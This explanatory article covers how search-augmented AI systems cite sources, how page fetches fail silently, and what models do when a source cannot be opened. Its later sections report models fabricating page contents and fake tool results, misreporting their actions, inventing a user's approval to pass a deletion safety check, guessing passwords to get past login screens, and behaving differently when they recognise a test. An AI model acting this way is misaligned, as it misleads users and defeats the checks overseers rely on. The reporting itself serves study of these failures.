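# Search tools and the trustworthiness of AI citations

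## How an AI system searches, reads and cites

An AI citation is a reference, usually a link, that an AI system attaches to a statement in its answer. Chatbots that can search the web generally add citations by default. Readers tend to treat these links like footnotes, as a sign that the writer found the statement in the source. How justified this is depends on how the system produced the link, which varies between systems more than the links' appearance suggests.

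### Memory and retrieval

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numbers inside it, called parameters, until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a vast body of writing. It then answers a question by generating one token after another, without looking anything up. The parameters still store many facts, and researchers call whatever a model can reproduce from them alone its parametric memory. This memory does not include where the facts came from, so a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" cannot trace the word back to its source pages.

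Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also gives the model documents to answer from. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages, indexed them, and connected the index to a language model with 400 million parameters. For each question, a second program called the retriever selected the few passages that matched best, and the model generated its answer from the question and those passages. Replacing the index updated the answers.

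A RAG system still uses its parametric memory when it retrieves documents. In one test, it correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues counted this as a strength, and it does improve accuracy, but it is a problem for citation because a correct answer can appear next to documents that contributed nothing to it. Memory and retrieved text can contribute to the same phrase. When the model generated a quiz question that named two Hemingway novels, a particular passage strongly influenced the start of each title, and the model then completed the title without depending on any passage.

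A search-augmented model replaces the fixed index with a web search. In *WebGPT*, an early example from OpenAI, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to operate a text-only browser by typing commands to search, click links, scroll, find phrases and quote passages. Each quote command saved an extract with the page's title and domain. When browsing ended, the model received the question and the saved extracts and wrote its answer from them. Human raters could check the answer against the extracts instead of researching the topic themselves. Nakano and colleagues warned that citations make an answer look more authoritative, so users may rely on it too much, and that rewarding a model for convincing raters, as they did, encourages it to cherry-pick its references.

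DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), paired each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Within a quotation, the model could produce only strings that occurred in the retrieved documents. Without this restriction, about 75% of its quotations were exact after the first round of training. GopherCite could also decline to answer. Human raters found its answers to factual questions plausible and supported 80% of the time, and 90% of the time when it skipped the roughly one-third of questions on which its own scoring predicted the worst answers.

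### One request, step by step

In an invented example, a reporter asks a search-augmented AI system what the city auditor found about the city's bus contracts. The audit is a PDF on the auditor's website, but opening it requires a login that the system doesn't have.

To search, the model has to write a tool call, a request in a fixed format that outside software carries out. A developer must first switch the search tool on. According to OpenAI's *Web search* guide for agents, asking for a search in the prompt does not switch it on. If the tool is on, the model might write the query "city auditor bus contracts report". In the simplest of the three modes in Microsoft's *Web search*, the model instead forwards the reporter's question unchanged and bases the answer on the top-ranked sources.

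The search returns a list of results. *Web search tool*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows a complete exchange in which the model has to find out when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model's query is "claude shannon birth date", and the result contains a page's title, its address, the date it was last updated and some of its content. Often that content is only a snippet, a short extract like those shown by search engines. Suppose the reporter's question brings up three results: the audit, with a snippet that breaks off after "The review of the bus contracts found"; an article in the local newspaper; and a page from the transit agency.

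The model's context is everything it has available while it answers, from the reporter's question to the search results. Not all the text that a search finds enters the context. With newer versions of Anthropic's tool, the model can write code that filters the results before they enter it.

Next the model may open some of the pages. OpenAI's *Web search* API documentation lists this as a separate action from searching and from finding text within a page. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* returns a page's text, cuts it off if it exceeds a limit set by the developer, and sometimes supplies a stored copy that is older than the live page. It opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, which Anthropic requires to keep a model from leaking private data through an address that it composes. This rule also prevents the tool from opening an address that the model has made up, but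 it doesn't restrict which addresses the model can include in its answer.

In the reporter's case, the system can't read the audit at this stage because its request for the PDF returns an error message, a login page or nothing. The newspaper article opens normally.

The model then writes the answer from both its context and its parametric memory, and the finished text doesn't show which it used where. A sentence about overpriced bus contracts might come from the newspaper article, from a guess at how the truncated snippet continues, or from recall of what auditors wrote about buses in other cities.

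A deep research agent repeats the same steps many times and then writes a long report. Classic RAG fetches the passages most similar to the question and answers from them, whereas an agent chooses its next search based on what the last one found. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one such product. A lead agent plans the work and hands parts of it to subagents, which search in parallel and send back summaries. The agent that writes the report therefore works largely from these summaries, and a mistake in one can end up in the report even if the writing agent misreads nothing.

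### Three ways to attach a citation

In the most basic method, the model writes the reference itself, as an address or as a title with author and year. It generates the reference the same way it generates the rest of the answer, so any kind of error is possible, such as an address that leads nowhere, a real address for the wrong page, or a real author with an invented date. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that early versions of ChatGPT, which had no retrieval, commonly produced broken links and made-up titles. When search results are in the context, the model can copy an address from them and will usually get it right, but nothing forces it to copy.

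In the second method, the system labels each document it gives the model, the model writes only the label, and ordinary software fills in the address. The sample instructions in OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, tell the model not to cite anything that lacks a label. OpenAI also advises developers to validate the citations before the user sees them. Anthropic's *Search results* uses the same method for a company's own documents, and each citation carries the title and source that the developer supplied. *GRASP* (2026), which presents a system for drafting the related-work sections of scientific papers, uses both methods. If the model writes numbers, software converts each number into an author and year by rule. If the model writes the author and year directly, software has to check them against the bibliography in case the model invented a citation.

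Pointing to a retrieved source almost entirely prevents invented addresses, but a valid link can still be attached to the wrong sentence. The pipeline in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) writes fact-checking articles, then uses fixed rules to repair malformed citations and replace file names with web addresses. These repairs raise its scores from an automatic scorer, but they don't check whether the source supports the sentence.

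Even in Anthropic's Shannon example, the reader has to open the source to check the whole claim. The citation is attached to the statement that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The extract displayed with it, which the tool caps at 150 characters, gives the date but ends before any mention of a birthplace. The full Wikipedia page may well mention Petoskey.

The third method adds citations after the answer is written, in a separate step that looks for a source for each statement. In Anthropic's research system, a program called the CitationAgent goes through the finished report and the collected documents and decides where citations belong. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes other versions that trace sources through signals inside the model, such as its attention patterns. The characteristic error of this method is to cite a source that uses similar words to the statement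 but doesn't support it. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) found this to be the main error in citations by Google's Gemini and by GPT-4 combined with a Google citation service. In the bus example, a search for support would easily find the transit agency's page, which is full of the words "bus" and "contract".

Researchers disagree about whether models should cite while writing or add citations afterwards. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets, almost entirely with one small model of eight billion parameters. On a fact-verification set, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but included only 27% of the sources it should have, while citing afterwards scored 75% and included 74%. They recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large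 Language Models* (2024) found that adding citations afterwards helped only with answers from models that cited badly, and made things worse for models that cited well. The two results are compatible if the benefit shrinks as models improve, in which case the second is the better guide to current systems. Saxena and colleagues also found that retrieval mattered a great deal for citing while writing, with correctness on the fact-verification set rising from 27% to 77% once the model had documents to work from.

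### Four questions for a citation

A reader who relies on a citation is assuming four things at once, and each of them can fail separately:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Did the system read it? That is, did the relevant text reach the model's context?
3. Does the source support the claim?
4. Did the model draw the claim from it?

The audit exists, and a link to it would take the reporter to a genuine login page, but the system only ever had half a sentence from a search snippet. A list of sources would not necessarily reveal this. OpenAI lets developers retrieve every address the model consulted, often more than the answer cites, but an address can appear on such a list without the model having had the whole page.

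Now suppose the newspaper article reports only that the auditor has begun to look into the bus contracts. The model opens the article, all of it enters the context, and the answer cites it for the statement that the city overpaid. The source is real and the system read it, but the article contains no finding, so the citation fails the third question. A citation can also fail an earlier question and still pass the third. If the audit did conclude that the city overpaid, a link to it would pass the third question by luck, even though the system never read the audit.

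The fourth question is whether the model's answer actually came from the source it cites, which researchers call citation faithfulness. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a document stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from parametric memory and then picked a document that agreed. The output is identical in both cases. They call the second case post-rationalization, and they consider methods that write first and look for sources later unfaithful by design. Requiring exact quotations doesn't help here either. GopherCite generated its claim before the quotation, and Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the quotation was the reason for the claim.

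Faithful and unfaithful citations look the same in the output, so testing for faithfulness takes an experiment. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a small open model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in the context. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citations for between 9% and 15% of claims moved to the text with the planted words. On a set based on web pages, 3% did. Other researchers had built three search agents from the same model, using training that rewarded correct answers, and these did no better.

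Wallat and colleagues had earlier found a much higher rate, 57%, when they planted words in relevant but uncited documents. They used a larger model and counted only the answers in which the planted words reappeared, so the two figures are hard to compare. Both experiments also show slightly less than the label suggests. If planting four words moves a citation, the citation depended on matching words at that moment, but the model may still have used the Ledger article the first time. Neither experiment covered the models that most people use today.

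None of the four questions is about whether the claim is true. Researchers asked WebGPT whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, and it replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues present the answer as a failure of the system, which sometimes quoted from unreliable sources.

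## How opening a source fails, and what the model is told

When a search-augmented model requests a page that doesn't open, it has only the tool's response to work from. The tool may return an error message, or it may return a login form, part of the document or an outdated version of the page in the same format as a successful result.

### Signalled and silent failures

A web server begins each reply with a three-digit status code. The code 200 means success, 404 means the page doesn't exist, 401 means the visitor has to log in, and 403 means the server refuses access. The code doesn't always match the content. Some servers send a page reading "Sorry, we can't find that" with the code 200, and a program that checks only the code will treat this error message as the page it requested.

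*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) sorts tool failures by the status the model receives. A signalled failure returns an error status, while an unsignalled failure returns a success status with content that is empty, garbled, cut short or out of date. This difference affected the model's honesty more than any other factor varied in the study. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" when a call appears to succeed, the information is insufficient for the task, and neither the model nor the user gets an adequate warning.

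The table lists the common failures and the text that usually reaches the model.

| Failure | What the model usually receives | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Page not found | An error code, often without a reason | Signalled |
| Access refused | An error code, or a page asking visitors to prove they are human | Either |
| Site's rules bar the crawler | An error code from the tool, if the tool obeys the rules | Signalled |
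| Timeout | An error code after a wait | Signalled |
| Paywall | The headline and opening lines, then a subscription offer | Usually silent |
| Login page | The text of the sign-in form | Usually silent |
| Page that needs scripts to load | Menus and footers, or nothing | Silent |
| Error page that reports success | An apology in place of the content | Silent |
| Truncated document | The beginning of the text | Usually silent |
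| Outdated copy | The full text of an earlier version | Silent |
| Wrong document | The full text of something else | Silent |

To notice a silent failure, unlike a signalled one, the model needs some idea of what the page should have contained, but it was opening the page because it didn't know. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke the tools of several AI agents. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported their correct sum, 32,000, as the total revenue, when the full table came to 48,750.

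Checking the result more carefully doesn't always help. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research databases by sending slightly wrong requests to their APIs, the interfaces that other programs use. Eleven answered at least one request with a success code and a wrong or incomplete result. Ten of them ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole database, up to 691 times too large.

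In a separate simulated test, Dip and colleagues tried a monitor trained to recognize normal responses. It raised an alarm in 3.5% of the runs with a fault and 6.2% of the runs without one, so it was useless for detecting faults. Sending the database further queries and checking whether the counts added up did expose the faults. An outdated report is hard to detect for the same reason, since its text is complete and reads normally. Finding the problem requires checking a second source or the live page.

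### Missing pages and blocked crawlers

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) sampled web pages from each year from 2013 to 2023 and found that 38% of the pages from 2013, and 25% of the whole sample, were no longer accessible. *Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024), on DSHR's Blog, quotes the breakdown as of October 2023, in which 16% of the sampled pages were missing from sites that still worked and 9% were on sites that no longer existed. When a page is missing, a working site can return a 404 error or redirect the visitor to its home page without notice, while a site that no longer exists usually returns no response.

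The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) estimates that the Wayback Machine has preserved roughly 15% of dead pages, but this helps a model only if it looks there. Pew's rates probably overstate the problem for a model working from fresh search results, because search engines drop dead pages from their indexes. These rates are a better guide when a user pastes in an old link or the model follows a reference in an old document.

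Website owners can also use robots.txt to ask AI companies to stay away. This public file names crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) and lists which parts of the site each may visit. Crawlers can ignore the file, and compliance varies between them, as Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*. OpenAI's crawlers have separate names for separate jobs. GPTBot collects training data, OAI-SearchBot builds the search index, and ChatGPT-User opens pages when a user's request requires it.

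A site that blocks only GPTBot can still appear as a source in ChatGPT's answers. Blocking OAI-SearchBot can keep a page out of the search results, in which case the model gets no failure notice because it never receives a link to the page. Blocking ChatGPT-User makes the page fail to open, if the crawler complies.

The share of sites that do this varies widely with the kind of site. Among the million most popular websites, 6.5% barred ChatGPT-User in August and September 2025, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) gives 4.3% for a set of 11,100 landing pages. Mehri and colleagues read the files of 569 startups in October 2026 and found that only 0.9% barred any crawler that opens pages for users.

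News sites are far more restrictive. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* found that 40% of major news sites barred ChatGPT-User, 49% barred OAI-SearchBot, and 71% barred at least one crawler used for live search, according to Search Engine Journal. The share varies with the sample. In FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, 39 of 70 large publishers fully blocked GPTBot, but only 16 fully blocked OAI-SearchBot. A search about current events is still much more likely to hit a blocked site than a search about business software.

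These counts also miss some blocks, because a firewall can block a crawler that robots.txt allows. *Make your site readable by AI agents*, a guide from the web-hosting company Vercel, warns that such firewalls give more weight to where a request comes from than to the crawler's name. A page that the AI system could not open may therefore open normally for a reader who clicks the citation, with no sign that the model never received it.

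### Pages that open without the right text

Many sites send an almost empty page along with scripts, small programs that fill in the text when a browser runs them. Anthropic's fetch tool doesn't run them. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Platform Comparisons*, an independent set of tests covering six AI products, found that several of the tools, including Anthropic's, often returned little or no prose from such pages.

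Long documents lose their later parts. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Claude-interpreted vs Raw* records a page that Anthropic's tool cut at 20,696 characters, perhaps 3,500 words, although the tester had set no limit. Claude attributed the missing text to scripts, and only measurements of the raw output revealed the actual cause. An auditor's report would usually be longer than 3,500 words, and its findings may well come after the cut. Anthropic lists the address, content and retrieval time as the parts of a successful result, but no field that marks the content as incomplete.

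A tool that reads stored copies of pages can give the model outdated text. According to Google's *URL context*, the documentation for a tool that opens web addresses for the Gemini models, the tool looks in an internal store of pages first and fetches the live page only if the store doesn't have it. In its limitations section, the same document says the tool does not fetch live versions at all. Either way, the model can receive last month's version of a page that changed yesterday. OpenAI lets developers restrict its web search to stored content, but live access is the default.

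An address can return the wrong document because its content has changed, which DSHR's Blog calls content drift. For instance, the address for an auditor's "latest report" leads to a different report each year. Servers can also send the wrong file. When Mehri and colleagues requested robots.txt, 496 sites answered with a success code, but 11 of those sent an ordinary web page instead. This was easy to detect because robots.txt has a fixed format, but news articles and reports have no such format to check.

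### What the providers' tools report

Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, found that turning on web search in the consumer Claude app adds a fetch tool, and that this tool has the same restriction on which addresses it can open as the one Anthropic documents for developers.

When a fetch fails, Anthropic returns one of eight error codes. Several are unrelated to the page: the address is longer than 250 characters, the model has made too many requests, or it has used all the fetches the developer allowed. Another covers file types other than text and PDF. If the tool tries to get a page and fails, the code is "url_not_accessible", with the explanation "Failed to fetch content (HTTP error)". There is no separate code for a missing page, a login, a paywall, a timeout or a block in robots.txt. According to a newer version of Anthropic's documentation, Claude receives the code and continues its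 turn, but "url_not_accessible" indicates only that the fetch failed, not why.

What the model should do next depends on why the source failed to open. After a timeout it could try again, and after a 404 it could look for a copy elsewhere. If the document is behind a login, neither is likely to work, and the model would have to tell the reader that the document requires a login.

Google's tool has a status for paywalls. Google Cloud's *UrlContextResult* lists it alongside success, error and unsafe content, but lists no status for a partial page. The paywall status seems to miss some cases. In *Error from testing URL Context Tool*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user named sseo asked for a summary of a Reuters article and got only the general error status. Gemini replied that it could not open the page, and that this "could be due to paywalls, login requirements, or other access restrictions".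 A reply in the thread made a similar guess.

Some failures are intermittent. In Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Gemini's URL Context Tool, Raw*, one address opened in two runs and failed in two later ones, although neither the address nor the request had changed. Agent Ecosystem Testing also found that when a page failed to load, the request as a whole still finished normally, and the failure was recorded only in data attached to the answer. A user of an app that doesn't display this data would have to rely on the model to mention the problem.

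OpenAI's record of a search shows when the model opens a page, but the documentation gives no error codes for a page that fails to open. *Class ResponseFunctionWebSearch.Action.OpenPage*, an OpenAI reference for programmers, lists a field for the type of action and one for the address, but none for the outcome. A developer who sees "open_page" next to an address can tell that the model tried to open the page, but not whether it received the text.

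### The audit behind a login

Suppose the reporter's AI system now tries to open the city auditor's report. If the auditor's server answers with the code 401, a tool like Anthropic's might return this:

```
type: web_fetch_tool_error
error_code: url_not_accessible
```

If the server redirects the request to its login page and sends that page with the code 200, the tool might return this instead:

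```
title: Office of the City Auditor
content: Bus Contracts Audit 2026. Sign in to view this document.
         Email. Password. Forgot your password?
         Other audits: Parks, Housing, Libraries. Contact us.
retrieved_at: 10:30
```

The tool treats the second fetch as a success. A careful reader would spot the problem from the words "Sign in to view this document", and a model may detect it too. The problem would be harder for the model to detect if the site sent a free preview with the audit's cover, table of contents and an introduction on why the auditor looked at bus contracts, because those pages are the actual start of the report.

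After either result, the context still contains everything the search returned before the fetch: the audit's title, the name of the auditor's office, the address, which might end in "bus-contracts-audit-2026.pdf", and the snippet, which breaks off just before the finding. The model can tell from these who wrote the document, what it is about, when it came out and that it reached some finding, but the context doesn't include the finding itself, which is what the reporter asked for.

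When a page fails to open, a model can also supply text from its parametric memory. In *Cursor can not read openai doc*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user asked a model to read a page of OpenAI's documentation. The model replied that the page needed "authentication/JS", which combines two possible causes, and offered to "summarize or quote what I know from prior documentation". The offer disclosed where the text would come from, but a quotation from memory can differ from what the page says.

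### How a failure notice gets lost

Even a clear error message helps only if it reaches the model that writes the answer. It passes through several programs on the way, and any of them can drop it. Singh and colleagues give the example of a database that returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 matching records, and an agent that then reports on "the records" as if it had them all. They call this silent amplification, because a harmless limit at one stage becomes a false claim at a later one.

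Tests confirmed 91 silent failures in 15 scientific resources, mostly biology databases, that agents reach through a shared collection of connectors. Of these, 52 arose in the databases' own interfaces and 25 in the connectors, so in most cases the information was lost before the model read anything. The count can't serve as a failure rate because the tests targeted suspected faults. The agent generally did mention obvious errors, such as a failed authorization, when working with a single tool.

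A deep research agent adds more stages. Suppose it sends a subagent to look for the audit, and the subagent gets the error code. The subagent's summary might read: "The City Auditor reviewed the bus contracts in 2026. The local newspaper has covered the review." Both sentences are true, but the lead agent can't tell from them that the subagent never opened the audit, and it may cite the audit along with the newspaper article.

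A single agent can also lose the notice. A model's context is limited, so some systems replace earlier text with a summary during long sessions. The summary can easily omit a one-line error from forty steps ago, but is likely to keep the audit's title, which has come up in several searches.

Keeping the full text doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. *FAMA* (2026) examines how open-source models fail at tasks with many tool calls. One typical error is failing to pick out the relevant information from earlier tool results, particularly when those results are long and poorly organized. By the time a research agent starts writing, the error code for the audit may be a single line among dozens of full web pages.

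## What models do when the source cannot be opened

The reporter's AI system has now failed to read the audit, but it still has to write something about the bus contracts. It can respond in four ways:

- Admit the failure: "I couldn't open the auditor's report, so I can't tell you what it found."
- Use another source and say so: "I couldn't open the report, but the local newspaper writes that the auditor has begun to look into the contracts."
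- Use another source, or parametric memory, without saying so: "The auditor is looking into the bus contracts," with a link to the audit.
- Invent the content: "The auditor found that the city overpaid by 12%," with a link to the audit.

If the model admits that it could not open the audit, or says what it used instead, the reporter knows that the audit still needs reading. The reporter can't tell this if the model uses a substitute without saying so or invents the findings. These two failures are hard to tell apart from the outside. For example, a model that writes what city audits usually conclude is both drawing on memory and making up this audit's findings. Tests usually count both as failures without separating them.

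Few of these tests involve web pages. In one that does, OpenAI broke the browsing tools of models that were using the web to answer questions, which is close to the reporter's situation. Most other tests withhold an image, a file, a tool or a field in a table, so their results apply to web sources only by analogy.

### Summaries of articles that never existed

In March 2023, ChatGPT had no access to the web, but many users believed it did because it answered when they pasted in an address and asked for a summary. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet*, made up four addresses on the site of the technology magazine Ars Technica, each containing a headline about the singer Taylor Swift. ChatGPT declined to summarize "Taylor Swift is secretly a panda" and an article about her discovery of a new breed of panda, saying both were fictional. It also declined one in which she argued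 for science education, because the address was dated March 2023, which it treated as a future date. When Willison changed the year to 2021, ChatGPT summarized the nonexistent article. According to the summary, Swift had tweeted in support of science education on the occasion of a science teachers' conference.

ChatGPT's refusals made what it invented more convincing. Willison knew that ChatGPT couldn't open web pages, but its refusals briefly made him wonder whether it had gained the ability. It was using only the words and the date in each web address.

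GPT-4, then in preview, was inconsistent, and Willison couldn't find a pattern in when it refused and when it made up an answer. When asked to list the processors on a Microsoft page about Windows 11, it replied that it couldn't access live websites, gave information from its training data up to September 2021, and recommended visiting the page. When asked about the nonexistent 2021 Swift article, it replied that Swift had written an opinion piece for Ars Technica, while the other model's account was about a tweet.

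The older ChatGPT answered the processor question with a list, as if it had read the page. Microsoft's requirements for Windows 11 had been public since 2021, so some of the list may well have been correct. An answer like this is harder to catch than the Swift summary because a reader who checks a few entries could find them correct and accept the whole list.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could look up stored copies of pages, handled the Swift address more openly. It searched for the address, then for the words in it, and replied that the article was not available. It then offered a summary "based on other sources", which didn't answer the question. The summary mentioned Swift's honorary doctorate and the landscapes on one of her albums, neither of which has much to do with science education.

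A model can also mislead users when it admits that it couldn't open a source. Willison gave ChatGPT the address of a Google document that anyone with the link could read. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't access the document and asked for "a publicly accessible link", but no link would have worked. A user who believed the reply would have spent time changing the document's sharing settings.

In August 2024, Willison added a note that ChatGPT had long been able to browse, so the demonstration no longer describes it. He warned that other tools might still pretend to open addresses. A model with web access can also still invent a page's contents. When a fetch fails, it has only the address to work from, such as "bus-contracts-audit-2026.pdf", as ChatGPT did in 2023.

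### Broken browsing tools

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes how the company tested the model, compares gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, the reasoning model o3. According to OpenAI, o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, and earlier models made up information when a tool was unreliable. OpenAI classes an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or what the model did. An answer that presents a guess as the content of a page would fit this definition, whether or not the model had anything like an intention to mislead.

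OpenAI traces part of the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results on training tasks. If the grader can't distinguish a real success from a convincing imitation, it rewards both. To counter this, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as a missing network connection. Others required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had switched off or set to return error codes. In a third group, OpenAI removed something essential from the user's request, such as the image a question was about.

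It then tested both models in similar situations. The image test used CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the charts deleted.

| Test | Deceptive answers, o3 | Deceptive answers, gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |

The fall is large in every row, which is good evidence that training can change how a model responds to a failed tool, so fabrication isn't inevitable. But about one answer in nine was still deceptive when the browsing tools were broken.

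It is less clear how far the improvement extends beyond the test. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on disabled tools and error codes, then tested it with broken tools, but doesn't explain how different the test tasks were from the training tasks. An error code is also the easy case, since Sethi and colleagues found that such a signal matters a lot for honesty. OpenAI's results don't show whether the rate would be much higher than 11% when a login form arrives with a success status.

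The card's section on deception also gives no sample sizes and doesn't describe how OpenAI classified the browsing answers. It doesn't separate the deceptive answers into inventions and undisclosed substitutions, or describe what the model did in the other 89% of cases. It would matter a great deal to the reporter whether the model stopped at "I couldn't open it" or went on to find the newspaper article and name it.

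OpenAI also ran an automated monitor on the models' chains of thought in conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. In a check on an internal set of conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The share of correct flags may be lower in real traffic if deceptive answers are rarer there. The 4.8% and 2.1% rates cover every type of deception, including minor ones, so they don't show how often a model misrepresents a web page.

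gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in one category, omitting citations more often when its instructions required them. OpenAI adds that in many of these cases there were no relevant sources to cite. Omitting a citation is then better than inventing one, but the model could instead report that it found no source, so that the reader knows why the citation is missing.

### Missing files and missing tools

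Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose system card appeared in April 2026. The test measured input hallucination, in which a model misrepresents what it has been given. It used two sets of 500 prompts, with no follow-up requests.

In one set, the prompt was a request to run code, read a file, execute a command or query a database, but Anthropic had not connected a tool for it. An honest model would decline and say that it lacked the tool. In the other set, the prompt was incomplete. It mentioned a missing attachment, contained an unfilled blank, or referred to an earlier conversation that never happened. An honest model would ask for what was missing.

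On both sets, Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate of the Claude models tested. The card presents the rates in a chart. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent summary of the card, reports that 84.8% of answers were free of hallucination for missing tools and 93.8% for missing context, so the model still made something up in about 15% of answers in the first set and 6% in the second.

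The same summary gives 26.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on missing tools and describes the difference as a dramatic improvement. That comparison is unfair to Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had selected prompts on which it tended to hallucinate. The best earlier results are a more useful baseline, and the improvement over them is still substantial. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided hallucination in 61.8% of answers about missing tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 80.8% of answers with missing context. The filtering probably also makes the prompts harder than ordinary requests for other Claude models, in which case Mythos Preview would do better in everyday use than its score suggests.

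Anthropic's researchers also read the answers and found that earlier models often wrote a fake tool request followed by a fake result, formatted as if a database or command line had responded. A user would have trouble telling this from a real result, although a log kept by the software would contain no such call. Mythos Preview consistently wrote that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command users could run themselves.

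A missing attachment resembles a web page that comes back empty, because the user's request implies that the document is there and the model has to notice that it isn't. But a web search usually returns something in the document's place, such as a login form, a snippet or an article on the same subject. This gives the model material for an answer, and the 6% rate for missing context doesn't show how the model would use it.

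Another of Anthropic's tests in the same card uses questions with false assumptions, including references to research that doesn't exist. Anthropic asked about each made-up item twice, once directly ("Does X exist?") and once as if it were real ("How is X typically applied?"). It counted a model as dishonest if it rejected the item when asked directly but accepted it when the question assumed it was real. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview was honest in 80.0% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 76.0%, a much smaller gain than on missing tools. The reporter's question has the same form as the indirect version, because asking what the auditor found assumes that the auditor found something.

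### Fewer inventions, but not fewer omissions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, reports a broader automated audit from September 2026. One AI model played the user, gave the model under test tools to use, and often made up the tools' results. Another model scored the tested model's behavior on several dozen scales. Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these investigations for each tested model, based on about 2,100 scenarios.

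The audit counts misrepresenting "the contents of files, tool outputs, or past user turns" as input hallucination. This covers more than the April test did and would include a false account of a page the model had fetched. Mythos 5.1 showed significantly less input hallucination than previous models. It also made fewer false claims to have completed or verified a task.

Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 scored about the same as recent models on its other measures of misleading the user, apart from flattery. Two of these apply directly when a source fails to open: "important omissions", which covers facts the user would clearly want to know, and "failure to disclose bad or lazy behavior", which covers omissions about the model's own earlier use of tools. If Mythos 5.1 paraphrased the newspaper article, cited the audit and never mentioned the failed fetch, much of the problem would be an omission.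 Anthropic's results therefore give some reason to think that outright invention is declining faster than silence about what the model didn't read.

This is weak evidence about web sources in particular. Anthropic averaged each score over all the scenarios, most of which didn't involve a page that wouldn't open, and it considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. It also acknowledges that the audit covers few very long sessions, only approximates work by several agents, and needs more scenarios with impossible tasks. Error notices are most likely to get lost in long sessions and when one agent summarizes for another, so the audit has the least coverage of the situations where a deep research agent is most likely to cite something it never opened.

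A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the audit of the next version, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal signals indicated that in 43% of the audit's transcripts, the model was treating the situation as a test and this had influenced a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. If it makes the model more careful to admit failures, real users will see fewer admissions than the auditors did.

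The September card also gives two sets of figures from outside the audit. During training, an automated classifier looked for episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks that several Claude models shared, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier flags only clear-cut cases. Anthropic also monitored Fable 5.1 while its own staff used it. In one instance, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model invented a quotation from the user to satisfy it. This is a clear example of a model inventing a source because it needed one to proceed, though Anthropic puts it among behaviors that occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

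### Guessing the password

A model that reaches a login page may also try to get past it. Anthropic observed this when training models to operate a computer by clicking and typing as a person would. Some tasks opened with a login screen but gave the model no password. Models that guessed common combinations, such as "admin" with "admin123", could get in and earn the reward for completing the task.

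Anthropic then built a separate test with different systems. All Claude models in public use tried to obtain or guess login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious break-ins in about 20% of runs. In response, Anthropic temporarily removed the computer-use training environments that rewarded or allowed such hacks, about half of the total, and added others that discourage them. These changes apply to future models.

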